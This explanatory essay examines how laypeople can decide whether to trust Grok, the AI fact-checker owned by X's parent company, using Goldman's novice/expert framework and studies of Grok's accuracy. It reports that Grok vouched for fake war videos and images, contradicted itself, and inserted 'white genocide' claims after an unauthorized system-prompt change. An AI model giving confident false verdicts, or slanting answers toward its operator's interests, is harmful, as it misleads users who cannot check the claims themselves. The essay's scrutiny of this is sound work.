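# How laypeople can decide whether to trust an AI fact-checker owned by a platform

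## What is a platform-owned AI fact-checker, and why is it hard to know whether to trust one?

A platform-owned AI fact-checker is an AI system, run by the owner of a social media platform, that judges or corrects claims on that platform. The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot on X (formerly Twitter). Anyone who doubts a post on X can ask Grok whether it is true and read the answer in the same conversation. Professional fact-checkers did this work long before chatbots could, and platforms have since enlisted volunteers as well. An AI system answers faster and takes on almost any post. But the company that runs it also owns the network where the claim is spreading, and may gain more from one answer than from another.

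People mostly ask an AI fact-checker for a verdict (true, false, mixed or undecidable) when they cannot judge a claim themselves. They are often no better able to judge whether to believe the verdict. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Its form here depends on how these systems work and who runs them.

### Asking Grok, and the notes that AI writes

A user who wants a post checked replies to it, tags the chatbot Grok, and adds a question, usually some form of "is this true?". The tag prompts Grok to check the post using current discussion on X and search results, and to publish a reply that anyone reading the thread can see.

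Grok usually replies within a few minutes. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X introduced the feature in March 2025, and found a median wait of 2.68 minutes. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked only at requests to check a post, and found that the median was down to 59 seconds in January and February 2026. X has since begun to limit replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Few people other than the person who asked see a typical reply. In the 2025 sample, the median reply had 44 views and no likes.

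Users see much less of the search than of the answer. The Grok models that draft notes for X, which are related to the ones that reply to users, can search the web, open links, retrieve images, and look through public posts and profiles, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The user gets a finished paragraph under a post. Wack and Warren sorted the answers by the sources given and found that most mention reports or searches without naming any.

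Those drafted notes belong to X's other system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on posts and rate each other's notes. Since September 2025, automated accounts called AI note writers have also been able to propose notes. These accounts work from feeds of posts that users have doubted, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok about the post. Human contributors rate each proposal, and a scoring rule called the bridging algorithm shows a note to everyone only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X, report that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached this Helpful status in June 2026.

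X has also tested a mixture of the two. *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (Engadget, February 2026) describes "collaborative notes," in which an experienced contributor requests a note, Grok drafts it, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. The system then decides whether a new version is an improvement. In every variant of Community Notes, people review the AI's draft before the general public sees it, but nobody reviews Grok's reply before it reaches the person who tagged it.

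### Who owns X and Grok, and what other platforms run

X and Grok both belong to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, xAI, which Musk founded and which makes Grok, acquired X's parent company in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The prospectus treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control, meaning that Musk was on both sides of each. Morningstar's investor profile, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, lists both the chatbot and the social network among xAI's operations. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

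The sale of shares did little to dilute this control, since SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes afterwards, enough to choose the whole board. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) names Grok among the sources that lifted the company's AI revenue to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. So one person controls the network, the chatbot that judges claims on it, and the company whose share price depends partly on both. Ownership alone does not show whether any of this changes Grok's verdicts.

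Other large platforms have adopted parts of X's approach. Meta has ended its outside professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced its own Community Notes, and TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar schemes, as Miller and colleagues note. Meta also has an AI assistant, but on Instagram people consult it in private. Grok's replies on X are public, so researchers can collect thousands of them, which is the main reason most evidence about platform-owned AI fact-checkers is about X.

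### What the two systems did with the same posts

Wack and Warren used that public record to compare Grok with Community Notes. They drew a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of a few stock phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 queries. They dropped queries about posts that had since disappeared, and queries about posts that were themselves replies, because contributors hardly ever write notes on replies. That left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. They then checked X's public data release of 1 October 2026 to see whether anyone had written a note on each post and whether it had qualified for display. Every post had had at least seven months to receive a note.

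Contributors wrote a Community Note on 15.6% of the posts that people asked Grok about, but only 3.3% (968 posts) ever displayed one. On the rest, users had no displayed note to compare with Grok's answer. Displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first person asked Grok, and only 55 posts already displayed one when the first question arrived. Grok's replies mostly took between 45 and 75 seconds.

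Wack and Warren used another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Of the 19,042 posts that received a true or false verdict, 51.4% were judged true. Across all posts with an answer, the split was 40.0% true, 37.9% false, 20.0% mixed and 2.1% declined. The sorting looks reliable where the verdict was clear. Two people read 100 of the replies, and when they and Claude both chose either true or false, they agreed at least 96% of the time. They disagreed more about what counts as mixed, which Claude chose more often than they did. Some users tag Grok to mock a poster rather than to ask a real question, but excluding queries that looked insincere raised the true share only from 51.4% to 53.2%.

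This even split sets Grok apart from the alternatives. X's rules do not allow a Community Note to appear if it says that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the sampled posts, and X displayed none. Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. In a collection of reports from 39 organisations, about 8% of verdicts were "true". Someone who doubts an accurate post will therefore seldom see it confirmed by a source other than Grok.

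The 51.4% figure describes what Grok answered and doesn't measure how many of the answers were correct. It makes it unlikely that Grok simply confirms or denies whatever people ask about, but a coin flip would also produce an even split. Wack and Warren also asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 how often they thought Grok answers "true", and the median guess fell in the band from 45% to 54%. The public seems to have a fair idea of what Grok tends to answer, but that doesn't tell them when to believe it. If the verdicts are even roughly right, a user's own suspicion is a poor guide, since posts that people doubt are about as likely to be accurate as not.

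### The novice/expert problem

A driver hears a grinding noise and visits two garages. One mechanic blames the gearbox, the other a worn wheel bearing. The driver doesn't know enough about cars to tell who is right, and cannot train as a mechanic before the car breaks down. Philosophers call someone in this position a novice, meaning a person who cannot judge a claim in a field from their own knowledge of that field. The term is relative to a subject and doesn't reflect intelligence, so a skilled mechanic can be a novice about vaccines.

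The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard modern statement of the problem in *Experts* (2001), where he asks whether novices can have good reason to find one supposed expert more credible than a rival while they remain novices. He traces the question back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor.

One answer is that a layperson cannot know whether to trust an expert. Goldman attributes a view close to this to John Hardwig, who argued in papers of 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. For example, a driver who is told that the gearbox is faulty hasn't noticed the sound and resistance in the gears that led the mechanic to that conclusion, and doesn't know what they usually mean. Hardwig still held that people can gain knowledge by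 taking an expert's word. Goldman objects that if the trust behind that knowledge is blind, it is hard to see how it could be rational.

Goldman replies by distinguishing two kinds of reasons. The driver lacks the mechanic's reasons for thinking that the gearbox is failing, but may still have reasons for thinking that the mechanic has good ones. For example, the mechanic may have fixed this model many times, or other garages may send him their difficult cars. The driver can have reasons of this second kind without knowing anything about gearboxes. Goldman illustrates how much they can matter with a man who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the make and colour of the passing traffic. The man has some reason to believe the stranger, but loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold, even though he has not checked any of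 the cars. A Grok user would be in a similar position on learning that the system had never opened the video it had just called genuine.

Goldman claims only that novices can have such reasons, not that they always do or that the reasons come easily. This is enough to deny that lay trust must be blind.

Much then depends on which statements a novice can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice cannot find out whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. Some esoteric statements use words the novice does not know. The novice understands others but still cannot assess them, and most of the claims people argue about on X are of this kind. For example, "This video shows last night's air strike" contains no difficult words, but almost nobody who reads it can tell whether it is true.

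A statement can also stop being esoteric. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. This is esoteric for ordinary people today, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. A novice can therefore learn something about a forecaster by waiting to see whether the forecasts come true, and can use that track record without being able to make such forecasts.

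### Five kinds of evidence, and what they ask of a machine

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival human experts, and says the list may not be complete. Each source has a counterpart for an AI system, though it is sometimes harder to get.

| Goldman's source of evidence | The driver's version | The question about an AI fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the experts give for their own view and against their rival's | Which mechanic explains the noise, and can answer the other's objection? | Does the reply give reasons and links that the user can follow, and does it deal with evidence against the verdict? |
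| Agreement from other experts | What does a third garage think? | Do other AI systems, newsrooms or Community Notes reach the same verdict, and could they have reached a different one? |
| Appraisal by people who assess experts, including formal credentials | Does either mechanic hold a trade certificate? | Has anyone other than the operator tested the system that users actually meet, and published the results? |
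| Interests and biases | Who earns more if the gearbox has to go? | What does the owner gain or lose from this verdict? |
| Track record | Whose past repairs worked? | How often have past verdicts turned out right, on a known set of claims? |

Goldman's case of two experts who contradict each other only partly fits X. There, the disagreement is usually between Grok and whoever wrote the post, who may have no expertise at all. In that case, the user's question is closer to whether to rely on Grok at all on this subject, with no second expert to compare it with.

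The third row is more complicated for someone judging an AI fact-checker than for the driver. The mechanic who holds the certificate also fixes the car, but an AI company may sell developers one version of a model through an API (a programming interface) and give users on its platform another version, the deployed bot, with different instructions and search tools. A good result for the version sold to developers is therefore only indirect evidence about the deployed bot.

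The five kinds of evidence are also not equally easy to find. Users can see the reply on the screen, and the owner's name is public. Goldman counts information about interests among the more accessible things a novice can find out, but thinks track records may be the best evidence. A driver can ask the neighbours about a garage's track record. Grok's is harder to check because its answers to other users are spread across thousands of separate threads, most of which hardly anybody read.

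### Why a quick answer on every subject leaves the problem standing

A system like Grok may not remove the novice's difficulty, even though it is easy to consult. In Goldman's setting, experts are scarce and the novice has to pick one. With Grok, anybody can put any question to the same source, get an answer in a minute, and ask again if it is unclear.

But people choose what to ask, and they mostly choose claims they cannot check. In Wack and Warren's sample, nine in ten of the answered queries were about whether a stated fact or event was true, rather than whether a quotation or an image was genuine. Among the posts whose subject the researchers could identify, the most common subjects were war and geopolitics (4,530 posts) and politics and government (4,378). Few of the people asking had been at the scene or read the bill. Some could surely have found the answer with a short search, and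 for them Grok is a convenience and the novice/expert problem hardly arises. The rest ask because the claim is esoteric to them. Grok's reply does not change that, and it is itself another statement they cannot check.

An AI fact-checker that covers many subjects is harder to assess. Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, points out that expertise belongs to particular fields and nobody is an expert on everything. He adds that a reputation for expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient for having it. A user who has found Grok right about football results has learned little about its verdicts on drug trials, and so needs fresh evidence of the kind Goldman asks for in each subject.

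Grundmann also describes a man called Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can quickly get the right answer to any question about it from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Grundmann holds that Max is still not an expert, because he cannot reason about the subject himself. This need not matter to someone who asks him a question, since his answers are excellent as long as his friend is excellent and available. A chatbot that searches before it replies may be in Max's position for a good share of its verdicts. The user then needs to know which sources it used and whether it can tell good sources from bad ones.

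Users can learn even less from the speed of a reply. Goldman allows that an expert who answers a rival's points quickly and smoothly may have thought them through beforehand, though he warns that practised debaters and coached witnesses can give the same impression. Users can learn at least something from a person's hesitation but almost nothing from Grok's response time, since half of all its replies in early 2026 arrived within the same thirty-second window, on subjects from sports to war.

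Many claims that a layperson can't check when they are made become easy to check later, when a bill passes or fails, or a video turns out to be three years old. In principle a user could go back and see whether Grok had been right, but few are likely to build up a record this way. In the sample that Bobek and colleagues collected, 76.8% of users appeared only once. That figure overstates how many people used Grok only once, because a random sample of replies will miss many of a person's other questions, and the feature was new at the time. But even frequent users see a small, haphazard selection of verdicts, and they remember best the ones that annoyed them. For a usable track record, someone needs to collect many old verdicts on claims whose truth is now known and check whether each verdict was right.

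## How accurate are these systems, and could a user find out?

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but he points out that scoring the expert's past answers requires knowing the correct ones, and a novice doesn't know them.

### How a novice can score an expert

Goldman's solution, which his eclipse example illustrates, is that a novice can score the claims that have since become checkable. Car repairs can be judged the same way. The driver with the noisy car cannot tell which part to replace, but can hear afterwards that the grinding has stopped. If one mechanic repeatedly names the right part, the driver can conclude that this mechanic knows something about cars, without learning what the mechanic knows.

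The mechanic could have been lucky, but Goldman replies that many of the questions people bring to experts have too many possible answers for luck to explain success. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the first engineers to land a craft on the Moon had to find a workable series of steps among countless others. By contrast, when Grok checks a post that is plainly true or plainly false, a coin flip would be right half the time, so a handful of correct verdicts is much weaker evidence than a handful of successful repairs.

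Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. But Goldman adds that once an expert has a proven record, novices can also rely on that expert's opinion of other experts. Most research on Grok's accuracy uses this method, counting how often Grok's verdicts match those of professional fact-checkers on the same posts.

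### Which claims a user can check later

Some of the claims that people bring to Grok eventually become as plain as the eclipse. Others never do.

| A post claims that... | What would settle it | Can the user see this directly? |
|---|---|---|
| the Senate will pass a bill this week | The vote | Yes |
| unemployment fell last month | Official figures | Yes, if the user trusts the statistics agency |
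| a video shows last night's air strike | An older copy of the video, or proof of where someone filmed it | Sometimes, with an image search |
| a new tax caused prices to rise | Estimates by economists, who may disagree | No |
| a general is secretly working for the enemy | Records that may never become public | No |

Only the vote closely resembles the eclipse. With the unemployment figures and the video, the user has to trust someone else, such as the agency or whoever traced the footage. This is still progress, because neither depends on Grok. But the claims that get settled tend to be those with plenty of published evidence, and Grok is probably more accurate on them than on the rest, so a record built from them may overstate its accuracy.

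The user also has to save the verdict the day it is given, because asking again a week later triggers a new search, which may find an answer that someone else has since published.

### How often Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers

The largest study of Grok's verdicts, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), gathered almost all the English-language fact-checking requests about posts that X users sent to Grok or to the X bot of Perplexity, a rival AI search company, between February and September 2025. The study has gone through several versions. The February 2026 version counts 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The latest, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275.

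In the September version, which Wack and Warren summarise, the researchers tested accuracy by having three hired professional fact-checkers rate a small sample of the posts (188). Grok 3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3%).

The February version was less favourable to the bots. On 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Renault and colleagues reported that both bots fell significantly short of that rate. On the larger sample, the gap between Grok's rate and the professionals' shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but more than half of that change came from the professionals agreeing with each other less often.

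Chance could explain much of this. A percentage measured on 100 posts can easily be ten points off, and one measured on 188 posts can still be off by about seven. The two versions may also describe slightly different systems, since Wack and Warren name the model, Grok 3, but don't specify whether its verdicts came from the bot's public replies or from the API. The larger sample deserves more weight, but it doesn't establish that Grok matches a professional fact-checker. Grok 3 is also now an old model, so the result applies to 2025.

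### Why 58% agreement does not mean 58% accuracy

The 57.9% agreement rate is further above chance than a comparison with a coin flip suggests, because the raters had more than two ratings to choose from. A post that Grok rated "mixed" and a professional rated "false", for example, counted as a disagreement. The professionals also disagreed with each other on about four posts in ten, and they cannot all have been right on those posts.

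Suppose, for simplicity, that every post is either true or false, that each professional is right with the same probability *p*, and that they make their mistakes independently. The probability that two professionals agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 59.3% of the time, *p* must be about 72%. A system that was always right would then agree with a professional only 72% of the time, because the professional would be wrong on the other 28%. Grok's 57.9% agreement rate would correspond to an accuracy of about 68%.

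The real ratings were less tidy than this, so 68% is an illustration, not an estimate of Grok's accuracy. But the example shows why researchers report how often the professionals agreed with each other alongside how often Grok agreed with them. A system that rated posts like a fourth professional would be expected to score about 59%, which is a practical ceiling. A system could exceed it by being more accurate than the people marking it, or by finding and repeating their published work, but even a perfect system would score far below 100%.

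Agreement can also make a chatbot look more accurate than it is. If Grok and a professional both rely on the same mistaken news report, they will agree and both be wrong. The model above assumes their mistakes are independent, but in practice people and chatbots use many of the same sources.

Comparing two bots gives a rough lower limit on their errors without needing professional fact-checkers. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, Renault and colleagues found that the bots agreed 52.6% of the time, strongly disagreed 13.6% of the time (one answered true and the other false), and differed by less on the remaining third. If the posts they strongly disagreed on have definite answers, at least one bot was wrong on roughly one post in seven, and there must be other posts on which both made the same mistake.

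Wack and Warren report much higher agreement. They checked 600 of Grok's verdicts from early 2026 against a Perplexity search model, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures exclude claims that Perplexity could not resolve, as well as Grok's "mixed" verdicts, which account for many partial disagreements. When Grok gives a clear verdict, another system will therefore usually agree. Mixed verdicts are harder to interpret. Of the 167 such claims that Perplexity could resolve, it judged 100 to be accurate, so a user shouldn't assume that "mixed" means false.

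Renault and colleagues also found that users in both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies that used professional fact-checkers or crowds of ordinary people found the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the difference is a quirk of one system, but it doesn't show that the bots were equally accurate about both parties. Testing that would require comparing error rates on each side's posts, and 188 posts are too few to do it well. In a survey experiment, the same researchers found that AI fact-checks shift what people believe.

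### What goes wrong in breaking news

An average over many posts can hide the occasions when people need an answer most. In June 2025, after Iran fired missiles at Israel, someone posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which drew more than 6.8 million views. The poster insisted that it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. Users did so 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* compares the replies. (DFRLab is a group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that investigates online disinformation.)

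Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Other replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok sometimes both affirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. Its replies improved, although a few still described the footage as real.

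A second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, shows how such a mistake can happen. Grok supported its verdict with accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN about Iran's strikes on Israel, but those reports had nothing to do with the video. A user who opened them might well have trusted the verdict more.

Grok did better on a claim that nobody could settle. When a viral post alleged that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently said it could not verify this. Its problems were mostly with images and a few accounts that looked official. For example, Grok gave users conflicting answers about whether one account was the voice of Iran's military.

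More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Google's Gemini just before it published each of its articles. Its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and sent it to each chatbot. In August the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Of the 33 made before the articles appeared, 23 involved Grok and 9 involved ChatGPT.

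Of those 33 errors, 27 concerned a picture or a video. Grok accepted an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances in London as real, and identified a fire near Glasgow's main station as a missile attack on Tel Aviv. Questions about whether an image or video was authentic made up about 5% of the answered queries in Wack and Warren's sample. Full Fact also published the number of errors without the number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39. Its list is good evidence that Grok is weak on images, but it doesn't show how well Grok handles claims about facts and events, which make up most of its work.

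Full Fact asked the same questions again after publishing its articles. Grok corrected several answers, often citing the article, but still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power station as real. In one case it withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that Mamdani was not the mayor.

The broadcaster RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* covers Grok's errors on X in the first days of the American and Israeli war with Iran in March 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a more mixed account of Grok in the same conflict. According to the report, Grok sometimes missed manipulated images, but at other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Iranian outlet Factnameh.

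### Why good evidence matters more than a clever model

These cases suggest that Grok is far better at repeating a correction than at working one out. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a direct test of this with other models. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. Each model had to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings a claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

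The researchers scored the models with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it chose that rating with the share of claims deserving that rating that it found. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the ratings were equally common. Models that worked from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average, and web search gave uneven results, with OpenAI's models gaining more than Google's.

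The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The summaries often contained the answer, so the result shows that a model can faithfully report a professional's findings, but not that it could have reached them itself.

Poor evidence can make an AI fact-checker less accurate than no evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on the same 63 claims under three conditions. The model was right on 87.3% of the claims with evidence that people had selected for each one, 81.0% with no evidence, and 38.1% with evidence from a simple keyword search. The sample is small, and the model may have seen some of the published answers during training, which would raise its accuracy without evidence. Grok's search is also surely better than keyword matching. Still, a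 drop of more than 40 points is too large to be chance. In the first hours of a war there is little good evidence and a lot of poor evidence, which may explain why a system that does reasonably well on average can fail so badly then.

### Tests of newer models

Grok still did poorly in the strongest recent comparison, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The test used 3,135 prompts about politics and current events, nearly half of them from real discussions on sites such as Reddit. Experienced journalists, policy experts and intelligence analysts set the standards, and AI judges applied them. On factuality, 57.1% of Grok 4.3's responses passed, compared with 91.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

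The standard was lenient, since raters marked a claim false only when the evidence clearly contradicted it. But the test graded whole responses to questions about the news, which can contain many separate claims, so a failed response is not the same as a wrong verdict on a post. The AI judge that checked the claims also ran partly on GPT-5.5, one of the systems being tested. Wilde and colleagues validated the judge against about 300 claims that experts had labelled, which reduces the concern about bias. Even if the judge somewhat favoured its own model, that would be unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points.

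NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including Grok, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The test used only ten claims, all false, so it could not show whether a chatbot wrongly rejects true ones. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and a few contradicted themselves from one day to the next.

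The evidence from autumn 2026 on the version of Grok that people actually use on X is mostly anecdotal. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in September Grok repeatedly vouched for an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence. Gizmodo journalists confirmed that the picture was altered by finding the original. One case cannot establish how often Grok is wrong, but this one is recent and is the same kind of mistake that DFRLab recorded 15 months earlier.

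### How many verdicts a user would have to check

Suppose a user tests Grok herself instead of relying on this research. She saves 20 of its verdicts, waits until the claims have settled, and finds that 18 were right. That is 90%, but Grok's overall accuracy could be quite different, because 20 verdicts is a small sample.

A standard way to answer this is the Wilson 95% interval. It includes every true accuracy *p* for which a score of 90% would be unsurprising, meaning that the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*:

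|0.9 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20)

The values of *p* that satisfy this run from about 70% to 97%. A system that is right 70% of the time would average 14 correct verdicts out of 20 but sometimes score 18 by luck, while one that is right 97% of the time would average just over 19 but sometimes score 18. The user's score is therefore consistent with an error rate of about one in three or one in thirty, which is a large difference for someone deciding whether to believe the next verdict.

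Twenty verdicts are enough to rule out pure guessing. A coin would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. They are not enough to separate a good system from a mediocre one. To tell a system that is 90% accurate from one that is 80% accurate, the user needs about 108 settled claims. This assumes the usual standards in statistics, a 5% chance of a false alarm (counting errors in either direction) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

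*n* = (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 108

If she asks Grok one question a week and half of the claims are eventually settled, collecting 108 settled claims will take her about four years. Comparing Grok with another system would take longer, since she would need about 199 claims for each system if she used different claims for the two.

The choice of claims matters as much as their number. Claims from professional fact-checkers' websites come with answers, but few are rated "true", so a system that never confirmed anything would do very well on them. A fair test needs a good number of accurate claims, and the user needs to pick the claims before seeing Grok's answers.

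### Why an old record may not apply to the next verdict

Even a record of 108 verdicts shows only how a system performed when it gave them. The company can replace the model behind its bot overnight, and the tests above involve Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.3, all within about 18 months. The company can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer, and the bot's replies may not reveal the change.

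A user also can't assume that a newer model is better. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites figures from the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, did so in 5.6%. Newer models are better at many other things, but sticking to a source is a large part of fact-checking.

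Accuracy can also vary a good deal by subject. The experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 included a second set of 55 claims, about climate science. With carefully selected evidence in both cases, the same model was right on 87.3% of the general claims and 70.9% of the climate claims.

Many published tests examine the API version of a model instead of the deployed bot, which is harder to test at scale. In the February version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that API versions of Grok agreed with the professionals more often than the bot on X did. The API versions' rate of agreement was not significantly different from the rate at which the professionals agreed with each other. On that evidence, anyone who judged the bot by the API version would have trusted it too much.

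An API version can also be less accurate than the product people use. Full Fact also tested through APIs, and when it published the errors it found, Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a channel that most people never use. Google's staff put the same claims to the Gemini website and reported that it consistently debunked them. But by then Gemini could find Full Fact's own articles, so this was an easier test. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the API, and added that Full Fact's questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. X did not reply. Only the companies can say exactly how their API versions differ from their products.

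### What one person can check alone

A user can run some tests without checking 108 claims or knowing anything about the subject. The easiest is to look for contradictions. Grok has often answered the same question many times on a popular post, and all of those replies are public. Anyone who scrolled through the thread about the airport video would have found replies that confirmed the damage and others that denied it, so some of them had to be wrong. If there are no other replies, the user can ask again in different words. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though, as Grok's were about the altered dinner photograph.

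She can also save a verdict on a fast-moving story and return to it a few days later, when a Community Note or a professional's article may have appeared. In *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026), Alexios Mantzarlis, a journalist who covers digital deception, introduced a public dashboard that makes this easier. It shows the posts that attract the most requests, with Grok's typical answer to each one and any Community Notes. The dashboard doesn't grade the answers, but a reader can use it to find old verdicts on claims that have since been settled. Mantzarlis thinks Grok may be more right than wrong over many posts, but strongly advises against relying on it for a single verdict about breaking news or images of war.

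A user's own short record of a fact-checker's verdicts is most useful when it shows poor accuracy. If 12 of 20 verdicts turn out right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the system is probably less than 80% accurate on claims of that kind. A user can learn in a few months that Grok is unreliable on a subject she cares about, but establishing that it is reliable would take far more verdicts than she is likely to collect before the next model arrives.

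## Does the owner's interest reach the verdicts?

Users can learn what an owner stands to gain much faster than they can score 108 verdicts, but that knowledge is harder to draw conclusions from. A user who knows that Musk has a stake in a claim still doesn't know whether anyone acted on that interest, or whether it changed Grok's verdict.

### What an interest is evidence of

Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and nothing else to go on, the novice is justified in trusting the rival more. In the simplest case, two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie. But a biased expert can also be sincere. Goldman's example is an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly, and whose reputation with them depends on giving strong testimony in the current trial.

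He supports the point with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports that non-profit organisations paid for reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those that drug companies paid for.

The gap is a good reason to be wary of company-funded research, but it doesn't prove that any one report was wrong, because companies may mostly pay to test drugs that already look promising. To blame the company's money for a particular conclusion, a critic would need to show that the company had an interest, that someone acted on it (by withholding bad results, for example), and that the conclusion would otherwise have been different.

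Ownership records show that Musk has an interest in some claims, and a line in Grok's system prompt can show that somebody acted on an interest. To show that this affected a verdict, someone has to compare the verdict with the truth, or with what Grok would have answered without the interference. Goldman notes that both experts in a dispute often have interests. This is usually true on X, where the person who wrote the doubtful post has a stake in it too.

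### What Musk could gain, and where it could matter

Some of Musk's interests are political. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) writes that Musk frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories. For example, he helped spread the allegation that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, which the Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed. He also has a commercial interest in SpaceX's share price, which partly reflects investors' expectations for Grok.

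Musk's companies also have legal interests. Techdirt describes a lawsuit in which civil rights and environmental groups accuse xAI of running gas turbines at a data centre in the Memphis area without the necessary permits. It also covers lawsuits over sexualised images that Grok made of real people without their consent. Musk has a personal reputation to protect as well, and X users often ask Grok whether he spreads misinformation.

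These interests could affect a verdict at several points, sometimes without anyone intending it.

| Where an interest could enter | How it could change the outcome | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff reward answers that fit the owner's views | Very little |
| System prompt | An instruction tells the model which views or sources to distrust | The prompts that xAI publishes |
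| Choice of sources | The search favours the owner's posts or products | The links, when a reply includes any |
| Which posts get an answer | The system skips some posts, or someone deletes replies | The replies that remain, but not the missing ones |
| Who may ask | Limits on free users change which posts people ask about | The limits, if X announces them |

Most documented cases involve the system prompt, perhaps because it is the easiest thing to change. It is also where outsiders can most easily catch a change.

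### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

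xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that whoever did this had circumvented its review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It reversed the change and promised extra checks on employees. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to IT-Online, so that the public could review every change.

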